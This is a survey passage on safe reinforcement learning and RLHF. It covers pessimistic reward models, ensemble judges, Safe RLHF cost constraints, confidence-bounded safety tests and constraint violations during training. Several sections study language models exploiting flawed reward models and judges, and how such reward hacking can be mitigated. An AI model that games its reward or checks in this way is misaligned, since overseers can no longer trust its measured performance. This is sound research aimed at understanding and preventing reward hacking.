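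In one experiment, a simulated robot had to pick up trash and stay out of a grey border region. It learned its hypotheses about the reward from only three comparisons between pairs of human demonstrations. The demonstrators had spent most of their time in the white central area, so it was unclear whether they valued picking up trash or being in that area. The table gives averages over 100-step episodes.

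| Method | What it optimises | Trash collected | Steps in grey region |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG-BROIL | Mean and CVaR over reward hypotheses | 8.4 | 0.1 |
| Bayesian REX | Mean over the same kind of hypotheses | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Preference-based RL | The single most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| RAIL | Imitation, with CVaR over trajectories | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| GAIL | Imitation | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Behavioural cloning | Imitation | 3.4 | 2.7 |

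The mean reward gave about equal weight to collecting trash and to being in the white area, so a robot could do well by idling there. But many individual reward hypotheses gave the white area a negative weight, and an idle robot does badly under those. The PG-BROIL robot had to collect trash to guard against them, so risk aversion made it work more.

RAIL is the only other risk-averse method in the table, and it is averse to risk over outcomes. Javed and colleagues attribute its poor result to this. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because RAIL imitated only the better demonstration from each pair and wasn't given the comparisons. Bayesian REX is a fairer baseline because it infers hypotheses from the same comparisons and differs from PG-BROIL mainly in ignoring the tail. PG-BROIL's result is for $\kappa = 0.8$, the best of the values tested.

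In a second experiment, a robot arm had to reach a target, sometimes past a region that no demonstration had entered. With PG-BROIL, the arm spent 1.7 steps per episode in that region and 102 on the target, compared with 13.5 and 94.5 with Bayesian REX. In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, and no other method scored above 1.7. Both results come from three training runs, and the arm's results varied greatly between episodes.

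Pure risk aversion ($\kappa=0$) worked poorly. In a navigation task where crossing a grey area gave an average reward of 5 but carried a 5% chance of a 500 penalty, the policy trained with $\kappa=0$ had a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the one trained with $\kappa=0.2$. Training was unstable when it depended only on the tail. Javed and colleagues suspect that the indicator in step 4 caused this, although a smoother risk measure gave similar results.

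### What the hypotheses leave out

All of these methods depend on the probabilities of the hypotheses. If the designer's objection to route B had probability $p$ instead of 0.2, the route's CVaR at 20% would be $8-75p$ for any $p$ up to 0.2. This falls below route C's 4 once $p$ exceeds about 5.3%. A robot would therefore take B if it assigned the objection a probability of 5% and C if it assigned 6%, and few designers could defend a prior to that precision.

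When a robot plans for the worst case among sampled reward functions, its behavior depends on how many it samples. A reward function with a probability of 1% has about a 10% chance of appearing among 10 samples and a 63% chance among 100. Drawing more samples therefore makes the robot more pessimistic, even though its beliefs haven't changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the robot would avoid good surprises as well as bad ones, such as an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava.

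A more serious failure occurs when no hypothesis is close to the truth. If Lavaland described terrain by its red, green and blue values, probably no linear function of colour would penalise lava and reward the right things elsewhere. Every hypothesis would then be wrong, and planning for the worst of them wouldn't reliably help. The model of the designer can also be wrong, because it allows for random mistakes but not for a designer who consistently forgets the same kind of harm. Brown and colleagues therefore state that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

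Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, try to prevent harms that nobody has described. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their agent also treats a large negative reward, $-L$, as possible. Once the agent has earned high rewards for a while, it avoids novel schemes, because they can add little and might lead to $-L$. When the value it predicts falls below a fixed threshold, it hands control to a safe mentor. They prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, and that no event a sufficiently simple program can recognise happens under the agent's own policy before it has happened under a mentor. The method doesn't need a list of specific harms, but it does need the mentor to be safe and the harms to be simple enough to describe.

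### Asking the designer about new environments

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will keep doing so until it gets more information. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines cautious planning with questions to the designer. The robot collects the environments it encounters during deployment into a batch. It then chooses a set of candidate reward functions and asks which one produces the best behaviour in each environment. After every answer, it updates its probabilities using the method from *Inverse Reward Design* and carries them over to the next batch. Other methods ask about hypothetical behaviour instead of environments the robot has encountered.

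Liampas tested this on 12-by-12 grids. An earlier method that asked all its questions about a single environment performed almost optimally after about 50 questions, but never fully identified the reward. With batches of five environments, the new method identified it after 30 answers, or 15 when it asked only one question per batch. With ten environments per batch, a single question answered in all ten was enough. When each new batch introduced features the robot had never seen, the method needed about 40 answers. These figures are probably optimistic, because a program that knew the true reward gave the answers. Liampas notes that a real designer would have to judge unfamiliar reward functions from the behaviour they produce.

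While it was still uncertain, the cautious planner roughly halved the variance of its reward across hypotheses in the test with new features. But it also gave up much of the reward and often stayed near its starting point, a failure known as *blindness to success*. The best of the four planners Liampas compared subtracted the variance from the mean. This rule can rank a route above one that is better under every hypothesis. Route B has a mean of 5 and a variance of 36, so it scores −31, lower than a route certain to earn −30, although B earns at least −7 under every hypothesis. CVaR avoids this problem because a route that is better under every hypothesis always has a higher CVaR.

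Designers can also use human feedback to repair the written proxy reward itself, as in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). In a simulated pandemic where the proxy's penalty for critical cases was 20 times too small, repairing the proxy took less data than learning a new reward from scratch.

### Does pessimism stop reward hacking?

Most recent work applies these ideas to language models. Developers train a *reward model* on human judgements to predict how highly people would rate an answer. They then train the language model to write answers that score well, or have it write many answers and keep the one with the highest score. Both methods tend to favour unusual answers, where reward models are least reliable. The pessimistic remedy is to lower an answer's score when the reward model is uncertain about it.

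One common way to measure uncertainty is to train several reward models, an *ensemble*, and see where they disagree. Developers can then average the scores, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from one formula for the adjusted reward:

$$\tilde r = -\tau\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big].$$

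As $\tau$ grows, $\tilde r$ approaches the mean, and as $\tau$ shrinks to zero, it approaches the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed, $\tilde r$ equals the mean minus the variance divided by $2\tau$. For other distributions, this variance rule can be too pessimistic. With $\tau=1$, route B has an adjusted reward of about −5.4 by the full formula but −13 by the variance rule, which is lower than the reward under any hypothesis. Variance estimates from small ensembles are also unreliable, with a typical error of about 71% for five models. Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR for heavy-tailed distributions, though their paper is purely theoretical.

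Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, built the pessimism into the reward model. They repeatedly took the highest-scoring of 64 answers from a language model and trained the reward model to score it lower relative to a reference model's answer, while still fitting the human comparisons. They then trained language models to summarise posts, with and without a *KL penalty*, the usual safeguard, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting point. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones.

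| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to severe reward hacking and the pessimistic one didn't. Pessimism could therefore replace the KL penalty on this task, but its best result was only 0.6 percentage points above the standard method, and using both safeguards together was worse than using either alone. Pessimism did better at writing positive film reviews, scoring 98.3 against 91.8 for the standard method. Xu and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the model can represent the true reward, which is false in the colour example.

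In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measure unfamiliarity instead of disagreement. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers to school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The network's errors are larger on unusual answers, so they subtract the error from the reward model's score. The table shows the accuracy of the answer chosen from 512 candidates.

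| Test | Reward model only | Reward minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline in the reward model's performance as the number of candidates grew. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best. This is strong evidence against that reward model, but weaker evidence that the penalty detects errors. In Yu and colleagues' example, the wrong answer that the reward model ranked first was also not in the required format. A preference for typical-looking answers would reject that answer for its format alone, and would also reject a correct answer that was unusual.

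Other studies report similar benefits. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes a reward model that outputs a distribution, and finds that penalizing its uncertainty keeps a language model stable over longer training. Singha also reduces the reward where human annotators disagree, which catches some uncertainty that an ensemble could miss. However, *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that more conservative training of reasoning models on a fixed dataset led to more reward hacking when the models later learned online. It proposes an intermediate degree of conservatism.

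Ensembles also have a limit that no rule for combining their scores can remove. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write each judge's score as true quality plus an error. If every judge overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores are exactly what they would be if long answers really were better. Neither the scores nor the disagreement between judges can distinguish the two cases. Averaging removes only the errors that differ. If $J$ judges have errors of variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

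$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\Big),$$

which never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$ when $\rho$ is positive, however many judges there are. In one test, four real judges reduced the error only about as much as 1.5 independent ones would have.

Afrin and Shihab also compared ways of combining five judges to choose among 32 answers to each GSM8K problem. The ensemble chose slightly better answers than single judges did on average, and it overstated their quality less. But neither taking the lowest score nor penalising uncertainty led to measurably better choices than averaging the scores. The test was weak, because the model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right and there were only 120 test problems.

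Detecting an error shared across an ensemble requires evidence from outside it. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but open-ended questions usually require another judge. Afrin and Shihab compared two such judges from different model families and found that the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

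## Learning reward and cost from human feedback under a constraint

A reward model gives each answer a single score, but people who rate an assistant's answers care about both helpfulness and harm. If a user asks how to launder money, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. A rater who has to pick the better answer must weigh help against harm, and different raters will weigh them differently.

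Developers can instead collect the two judgements separately, train a reward model on one and a cost model on the other, and limit the cost. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach for language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It treats training as a CMDP in which the policy is the language model, the state is the prompt $x$, and the action is the whole response $y$.

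### Separate judgements and separate models

Dai and colleagues first had crowdworkers label each response as safe or harmful. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and financial crime. The crowdworkers then ranked responses to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on harmlessness, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

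Training fits the reward model $R(x,y)$ to the helpfulness rankings by making the observed rankings as likely as possible under the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which people prefer response $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(R(x,y)-R(x,y'))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$.

The cost model $C(x,y)$ learns from the harmlessness rankings and from the safety labels. If $y^+$ is the more harmful response of a pair and $y^-$ the less harmful one, its training loss is the average of

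$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y^+)-C(x,y^-)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s^+C(x,y^+)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s^-C(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are $1$ for a response labelled harmful and $-1$ for one labelled safe. The first term puts the two responses in the right order. The other two push harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it, so that the sign of the cost has a meaning.

### Training against the learned cost

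Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues considered this too difficult to guarantee with RL, so they used an ordinary CMDP budget, which limits the average cost to $d$.

Because safe responses have negative costs, they can offset harmful ones. If three quarters of a model's responses have a cost of $-2$ and the rest have a cost of $6$, the mean cost is zero even though a quarter of the responses are harmful. A lower budget allows less of this offsetting. Dai and colleagues used a budget of $0$ in the first of three training rounds and $-3$ in the other two.

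Each training step has four parts:

1. The language model responds to a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the responses.
2. The algorithm updates a moving average of the cost, which serves as its estimate of $J_C=\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]$.
3. It improves the language model on $R-\lambda C$, divided by $1+\lambda$ so that a large multiplier doesn't make the updates larger. The update also includes the usual KL penalty.
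4. It updates the multiplier by $\lambda \leftarrow \lambda\,e^{\eta\lambda(J_C-d)}$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

The last step applies the usual multiplier update to the logarithm of $\lambda$, which keeps $\lambda$ positive but makes it grow back slowly once it is small. With the step size of 0.04 from the later rounds and a mean cost 3 above the budget, one update increases a multiplier of 1 by about 13% and a multiplier of 0.01 by about 0.1%.

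Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. In each round they collected new responses and judgements and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round on, researchers also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. Crowdworkers labelled 53.1% of Alpaca's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.5% of the final model's. The final model's gains in human comparisons imply that it would beat Alpaca about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

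Other researchers have extended the approach beyond single text responses. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied it to models that also process other media, and reported improvements of about 34% in both safety and helpfulness. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats a conversation as a CMDP with no fixed end. It proves that two algorithms that learn from human preferences without fitting a reward model converge to a global optimum. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds the requirement that every policy used to collect feedback satisfy the constraints, so the problem also involves safe exploration.

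### Checking more than the training average

Safe RLHF estimates the mean cost from the same responses it trains on, and it puts no limit on the chance that the finished model's true mean is over budget. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a separate test. Their method, HC-RLHF, reserves some prompts and trains on the rest under a stricter constraint, which adds a multiple of the cost's standard deviation to its mean. The trained model then responds to the $m$ reserved prompts, and the method computes an upper confidence bound on the mean cost:

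$$\bar C + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}.$$

Here $\bar C$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the $m$ costs, and $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ comes from Student's $t$-distribution. If the bound is within budget, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model. The probability of returning a model whose mean cost is over budget is then at most $\delta$.

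The proof assumes the average cost is normally distributed, which is a reasonable approximation when $m$ is large. It also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues warn that the guarantee can weaken when users rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

In 30 trials with $\delta=0.1$, HC-RLHF never returned an over-budget model. A method that failed 10% of the time would do this well only about 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. But every trained model passed the test, so the trials mainly show that the stricter training constraint worked. In another experiment, with one run for each, HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF both met budgets of 0, $-4$ and $-7$, but only HC-RLHF met budgets of $-9$ and $-12$. GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts and rated HC-RLHF's more helpful in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. It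 rated them more harmless in 46% and less harmless in 29%.

The confidence margin accounts for sampling error in the mean and reflects little about how bad the worst responses are. With 4,000 test prompts and $\delta=0.1$, it is about 2% of a standard deviation. If the delivery robot took 4,000 test trips on route A, the upper bound on its mean cost would be about 10.6, well within a budget of 25, even though one trip in ten would end in an accident.

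Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, address the tail by comparing the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model, usually the model before RL. Let $Q(q)$ be the cost that a share $q$ of responses stay at or below. If the new model's $Q_\pi(q)$ is no higher than the reference's $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)$ at every $q$, its costs are lower in the sense of *first-order stochastic dominance*. Their method, RAD, uses a softer condition, which requires a weighted improvement of at least $g$:

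$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\big)^+dq\ \ge\ g.$$

The weights $w$ determine which part of the distribution matters. They also define a risk measure, $\rho_w=\int_0^1 w(q)\,Q(q)\,dq$, called a *spectral risk measure* if the weights are non-negative, average 1 and never fall as $q$ rises. Equal weights give the mean. A weight of $1/\alpha$ on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of responses, and zero on the rest, gives CVaR. For any such weights,

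$$\rho_w(\mathrm{ref})-\rho_w(\pi)=\int_0^1 w\,(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}-Q_\pi)^+dq-\int_0^1 w\,(Q_\pi-Q_{\mathrm{ref}})^+dq.$$

The first integral adds up the improvements and the second adds up the deteriorations. If nothing deteriorates, satisfying RAD's constraint reduces the risk measure by at least $g$. But the constraint contains only the first integral, so a policy can satisfy it through gains in one part of the distribution despite losses in another. Suppose the delivery robot's reference is route B, which always costs 15. With equal weights, route A improves on it by 15 in 90% of trips, so the first integral is 13.5, which satisfies a required improvement of 10. But route A's mean cost is only 5 lower, and its accidents cost 85 more than a trip on B. With CVaR weights at 10%, route A shows no improvement and fails the constraint. Chittepu and colleagues report that the deteriorations usually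 shrink towards zero as training converges, but the constraint doesn't guarantee this.

They tested RAD on Qwen2.5-3B, another small open model. The table gives the share of responses that the learned cost model classified as safe. It also gives the results of using GPT-4o-mini to compare RAD with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. The power and exponential weights increase gradually towards the worst responses. All figures are averages of three runs.

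| Method | Judged safe | HarmBench: less harmful than Safe RLHF | HarmBench: more harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

With equal weights, RAD did no better than Safe RLHF, so the benefit seems to come from the extra weight on the tail. The CVaR version had the most responses judged safe, but it was less helpful than Safe RLHF, and its small lead on HarmBench is within the variation between runs. The power and exponential versions did better on HarmBench and were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

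### Whether the multiplier has to adapt

An adaptive multiplier is another quantity to tune and can make training unstable. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly et al., 2025) replaces it with a fixed weight $\lambda$, so the penalty is $\lambda$ times the amount by which the mean cost exceeds the budget.

A short argument bounds the violation. The best policy under this penalty scores at least as well as the best policy within budget, which pays no penalty. The penalty can therefore be no larger than the difference between their rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the mean cost exceeds the budget by at most $R_{\max}/\lambda$, so $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$ keeps the excess within $\varepsilon$. (Pandit and colleagues state this condition for rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, but that range requires twice the coefficient.)

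The bound can be very loose. With rewards of up to 10, it requires a coefficient of 10 to keep the excess within 1, but for the delivery robot with a budget of 5, a coefficient slightly above 0.6 is enough to eliminate the excess. The bound also applies only to the optimal policy, which training may not find. Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate coefficient by trial in their experiments, without using $R_{\max}$, so the theorem's condition may not have held.

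Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the language model unchanged and apply the trade-off when it responds. Their method, LARA, relies on the KL penalty. For a fixed multiplier and a KL coefficient $\beta$, the best policy is

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(x,y)-\lambda C(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

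where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model. This policy is unique, so the KL penalty removes the indifference that made a fixed price insufficient for the delivery robot. Suppose the robot's reference policy tosses a fair coin between A and C. At $\lambda=0.6$ the two routes have the same score, so the new policy keeps the reference's proportions. The coin toss, which exactly uses a budget of 5, is now the only optimum.

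The mean cost of $\pi_\lambda$ never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so LARA can find the right $\lambda$ by binary search. It samples several responses to each of a small set of prompts, uses the formula to estimate the mean cost at different values of $\lambda$, and stops when the estimate meets the budget. In deployment, the system uses *best-of-N*, in which the model generates $N$ responses to each prompt and the system returns the one with the highest $R-\lambda C$. This only approximates $\pi_\lambda$, because as $N$ grows, it becomes more likely to return the single highest-scoring response. LARA can also guide the choice of each word, but Chittepu and colleagues describe that version as a heuristic.

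They prove that the estimated multiplier is close to the right one given enough prompts and responses. The number required can be enormous, because the error bound grows exponentially with the size of the scores relative to $\beta$. If $R-\lambda C$ can be as large as $5\beta$, the bound includes a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly half a billion. In their tests, the estimate was much more accurate than the bound suggests. Multipliers smaller than the estimate put best-of-N over budget, and larger ones met the budget but reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. On 1,024 test prompts, best-of-N had the best trade-off of the methods that don't retrain the model, and Safe RLHF had the best overall.

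Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness, weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than Safe RLHF. In theory, by the formula for $\pi_\lambda$, a fixed weight equal to the optimal multiplier has the same optimal policy as the constrained problem. The result is therefore better evidence that the right weight is hard to guess than that no fixed weight would work.

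### What the guarantees apply to

HC-RLHF bounds the mean of the learned costs, RAD compares their quantiles, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* limits their average excess, and LARA finds a multiplier for them. These guarantees apply to the learned costs rather than to harm itself, so if the cost model gives a harmful response a low cost, a policy can satisfy any of the constraints and still produce that response.

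Dai and colleagues' third cost model classified 86% of test responses correctly as safe or harmful. Pandit and colleagues found much larger errors on other data. They scored 1,000 responses from a model trained with Safe RLHF, and its own cost model rated only 94 as safe. A new cost model rated 786 as safe, and human experts agreed on 714 of those, so the original had wrongly classified more than 600 safe responses as harmful. On XSTest, an outside benchmark that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, the original cost model gave the same policy's responses a score of 0.07. The new one gave them 0.91, close to the human score of 0.89.

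Pandit and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that the original cost model reacts to words such as "lock picking" whatever the context. For example, it gave a high cost to a response that told a novelist to have the character call a locksmith. The second is the training loss. Six responses to a prompt produce 15 comparisons but only six safety labels, so the comparisons can push a safe response's cost above zero just because the other responses are safer.

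Their replacement is a classifier trained on 2,500 responses labelled safe or harmful, including safe responses that contain alarming words. Its cost is between 0 and 1, so safe responses can no longer offset harmful ones with large negative costs. Dai and colleagues had also tried using a classifier's output as the cost and found that it improved harmlessness much less than their own cost model did. The two groups used different data, which may explain the disagreement. In comparisons on 1,172 prompts, human raters judged *Certifiable Safe RLHF* more harmless than Safe RLHF 677 times and less harmless 455 times. The method changes both the cost model and the penalty, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

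HC-RLHF and LARA have a different problem because they train their cost models only on comparisons. Adding 5 to the cost of every response changes neither the comparisons nor the Bradley–Terry loss, so training on that loss doesn't make zero the boundary between safe and harmful responses. A model can therefore pass HC-RLHF's test at a budget of 0 with any share of harmful responses, depending on where training placed the zero. RAD's constraint avoids this problem because a constant added to both distributions cancels out, but RAD's count of safe responses still depends on the zero.

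### Errors at the edge of the budget

An error in the cost model matters most when the constraint affects the policy. If the optimal multiplier is positive, the best policy uses the whole budget to gain more reward, which leaves no margin for error in the cost model.

Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 5 and its cost model records each accident on route A as 80 when the true cost is 100. The recorded mean cost of A is 8, so the robot takes A on 62.5% of its trips instead of half. The robot's true mean cost is then 6.25, which is 25% over budget. With a budget of 25, the same error doesn't change the robot's behavior, because always taking A is within budget under both the recorded and true costs.

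Optimisation also favours the responses whose costs the model underestimates most. Suppose route A has two identical versions, but the cost model records accidents correctly on the first and at half their true cost on the second. Both have a true mean cost of 10, but the second has a recorded mean cost of 5, so with a budget of 5 the robot always takes the second. The model's accuracy on the first makes no difference. A cost model's average accuracy on test data can therefore be a misleading guide to how it will perform once a policy has trained against it.

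An error in the budget has a similar effect. If the operator sets it at 6 instead of the intended 5, the robot takes A on 60% of its trips. A constant error in the cost model is equivalent to an error in the budget. A cost model trained only on comparisons has an arbitrary zero, so using it has the same effect as changing the budget by an arbitrary amount.

A stricter budget during training helps if the margin is large enough. HC-RLHF bases its margin on sampling error, so the margin shrinks as the number of prompts grows. The cost model's error doesn't shrink, so collecting more prompts can leave the policy less protected against that error.

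*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes training against the worst objective in a specified set. It shows that constrained RL is a special case in which the set contains different multipliers for the same cost function. A constraint therefore protects against putting the wrong weight on cost, but not against errors in the cost function itself. To protect against those errors, the designer has to add other plausible cost functions to the set, much as *Inverse Reward Design* considers other plausible rewards. Liu and colleagues tested their algorithm on a very small language model, Pythia-70m, but only to see whether training converged.

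### Errors in the tail

Errors about bad episodes matter more under a CVaR limit than under a mean limit. CVaR gives the worst outcomes a weight of $1/\alpha$, so an error in the cost of a bad episode can count up to $1/\alpha$ times as much as it does in the mean, or ten times as much at $\alpha=0.1$. If the cost model puts the cost of each accident on route A at 90 when it is 100, it underestimates the mean by 1 (9 instead of 10) and the CVaR at 10% by 10 (90 instead of 100). If the robot instead estimates the accident rate as 9% when it is 10%, both estimates are too low by the same amounts.

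This doesn't always make CVaR proportionally less accurate. On route A, both measures are 10% too low. An error that affects every episode equally also shifts both measures by the same amount, because the weights average 1. The amplification matters most when errors are concentrated in the bad episodes, which is likely for a learned cost model because its training data contains few examples of rare, severe harm. False alarms can have a similar effect. If a cost model gives high costs to harmless responses that contain alarming words, those responses fill the worst tenth, and a CVaR limit mostly trains the language model to avoid those words.

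*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) analyses this amplification when an adversary corrupts the feedback. The agent doesn't know the reward function and maximises the CVaR of its return. After each episode, a person compares the agent's trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory. The adversary sees each answer and can reverse up to $F$ answers in $K$ episodes. The agent sees the answer only after any reversal and can't ask again.

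A reversed answer does the most damage when it concerns features of the trajectory that earlier comparisons have revealed little about. Ni and Lai therefore give such comparisons less weight. Their algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Estimate the reward from the weighted comparisons so far, and construct a set of rewards that should contain the true one even after $F$ reversals.
2. Choose the policy with the highest CVaR under the most favourable reward in that set, with the return so far as part of the state.
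3. Run the policy for one episode and calculate $u$, a measure of how uncertain the agent is about this trajectory's features.
4. Set the comparison's weight to $\min(1,\chi/u)$, where $\chi$ is a fixed cap, before receiving the answer.
5. Receive the answer and add it to the data.

The cap limits how far any one reversal can move the estimate. Ni and Lai measure performance by *regret*, the total difference over all episodes between the best achievable CVaR and that of the policy used. If the agent knows how the environment works and the reward is a weighted sum of $n$ known features, the regret grows at most as fast as

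$$n\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}}+\frac{nF}{\alpha},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on how strongly people's answers respond to differences in reward. The first term is the cost of learning from honest but noisy comparisons, and the second is the cost of corruption. Going from $\alpha=1$, the ordinary mean, to $\alpha=0.1$ multiplies the first by about 3.2 and the second by 10. Random errors partly cancel, while an adversary can aim every reversal at the tail. If the agent must also learn how the environment works, the bound gains another term proportional to $1/\alpha$.

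The tests used a small artificial problem with two steps, nine possible controllers and four outcomes. With $\alpha=0.2$, the adversary could reverse 20 of 6,000 answers. Ni and Lai compared their algorithm with a version that allowed for corruption but gave every comparison full weight. Each figure in the table averages ten trials, and the ranges cover four kinds of attack.

| Environment | Regret with uncertainty weights | Regret with equal weights |
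|---|---|---|
| Known | 2,603–2,700 | 5,367–5,505 |
| Learned from experience | 3,559–3,630 | 5,943–6,026 |

Weighting roughly halved the regret in the known environment. A simpler method that ignored possible corruption could have lower regret than the methods that allowed for it, but its set of plausible rewards became unreliable. With 80 reversals in the known environment, the set failed to contain the true reward throughout training in all ten trials. In these tests, the protection could therefore add more regret than the attack did, although only the protected methods have a guarantee.

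The guarantee also requires an upper limit on the number of reversals, and it is useful only if that limit is small relative to the number of episodes. This condition fits an attacker with limited access better than it fits a blind spot that all raters share. If raters overlook the same harm in 1% of comparisons, $F$ is 60 after 6,000 episodes and 600 after 60,000. The corruption term then grows in proportion to $K$, so the bound no longer ensures that the average regret per episode falls towards zero.

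## Keeping within the constraint while the policy is still learning

An agent can exceed its budget even when the cost signal is perfectly accurate, because it first has to find out which policies are costly. The standard method for solving a CMDP doesn't prevent this, because it raises the multiplier only after the agent has incurred too much cost.

Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 5, chooses between routes A and C, and starts with a multiplier $\lambda$ of zero. After every batch of 100 trips, it subtracts the budget from its mean cost, multiplies the result by 0.02 and adds that to $\lambda$. It begins with A, whose mean cost is 10, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.1 per batch. Route C becomes the better choice only when $\lambda$ passes 0.6, which takes seven batches if the robot breaks ties in favour of A. By then it has had about 70 accidents, twice as many as the budget allows. One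 batch on C brings $\lambda$ back to 0.6, so the robot returns to A and then keeps alternating between the two. A high starting multiplier would avoid the first seven batches on A, but $\lambda$ would fall while the robot used C, and the alternation would still begin.

*Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020) notes that policy gradient methods for constrained MDPs guarantee safety only approximately, and only after enough training.

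### How to count violations

Whether the alternating robot counts as safe depends on the measure. In the table, $\pi_k$ is the policy in batch $k$, and the last column covers $K$ batches of alternation.

| Measure | Formula | Alternating robot |
|---|---|---|
| Violation by the final policy | $(J_c(\pi_K)-d)^+$ | 5 or 0, depending on when training stops |
| Total violation, with cancellation | $\sum_k (J_c(\pi_k)-d)$ | 0 |
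| Total violation, without cancellation | $\sum_k (J_c(\pi_k)-d)^+$ | $2.5K$ |
| Worst violation by any policy | $\max_k (J_c(\pi_k)-d)^+$ | 5 |

Multiplier methods control the total with cancellation, because the multiplier $\lambda$ is in effect a running total of the excesses. A proof that $\lambda$ stays small therefore bounds this total, but not the total without cancellation.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, call the two totals *weak* and *strong* regret, and apply the same distinction to lost reward. They point out that an algorithm can have zero weak regret while breaking the constraint in every second episode, as the robot does. Their remedy adds two terms to the Lagrangian:

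$$\mathcal{L}_\tau(\pi,\lambda) = \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) + \tau\Big(\mathcal{H}(\pi) + \tfrac12\lambda^2\Big).$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ measures how random the policy is. Like LARA's KL penalty, it makes the robot choose by a fair coin toss when its options tie at $\lambda=0.6$. The other term shrinks $\lambda$ slightly at every update and damps the swings. It also leaves the solution over budget by about $\tau\lambda$, so $\tau$ has to shrink as the number of episodes grows.

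With this change, Müller and colleagues prove that strong regret grows no faster than $K^{0.93}$ over $K$ episodes. This was the first such result for an efficient algorithm that updates the policy and multiplier together, but the bound is weak because, ignoring constants, it allows 38% of a million episodes to exceed the budget by 1 or more. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) improves the rate to $\sqrt{K}$, which is the best possible and would allow 0.1%.

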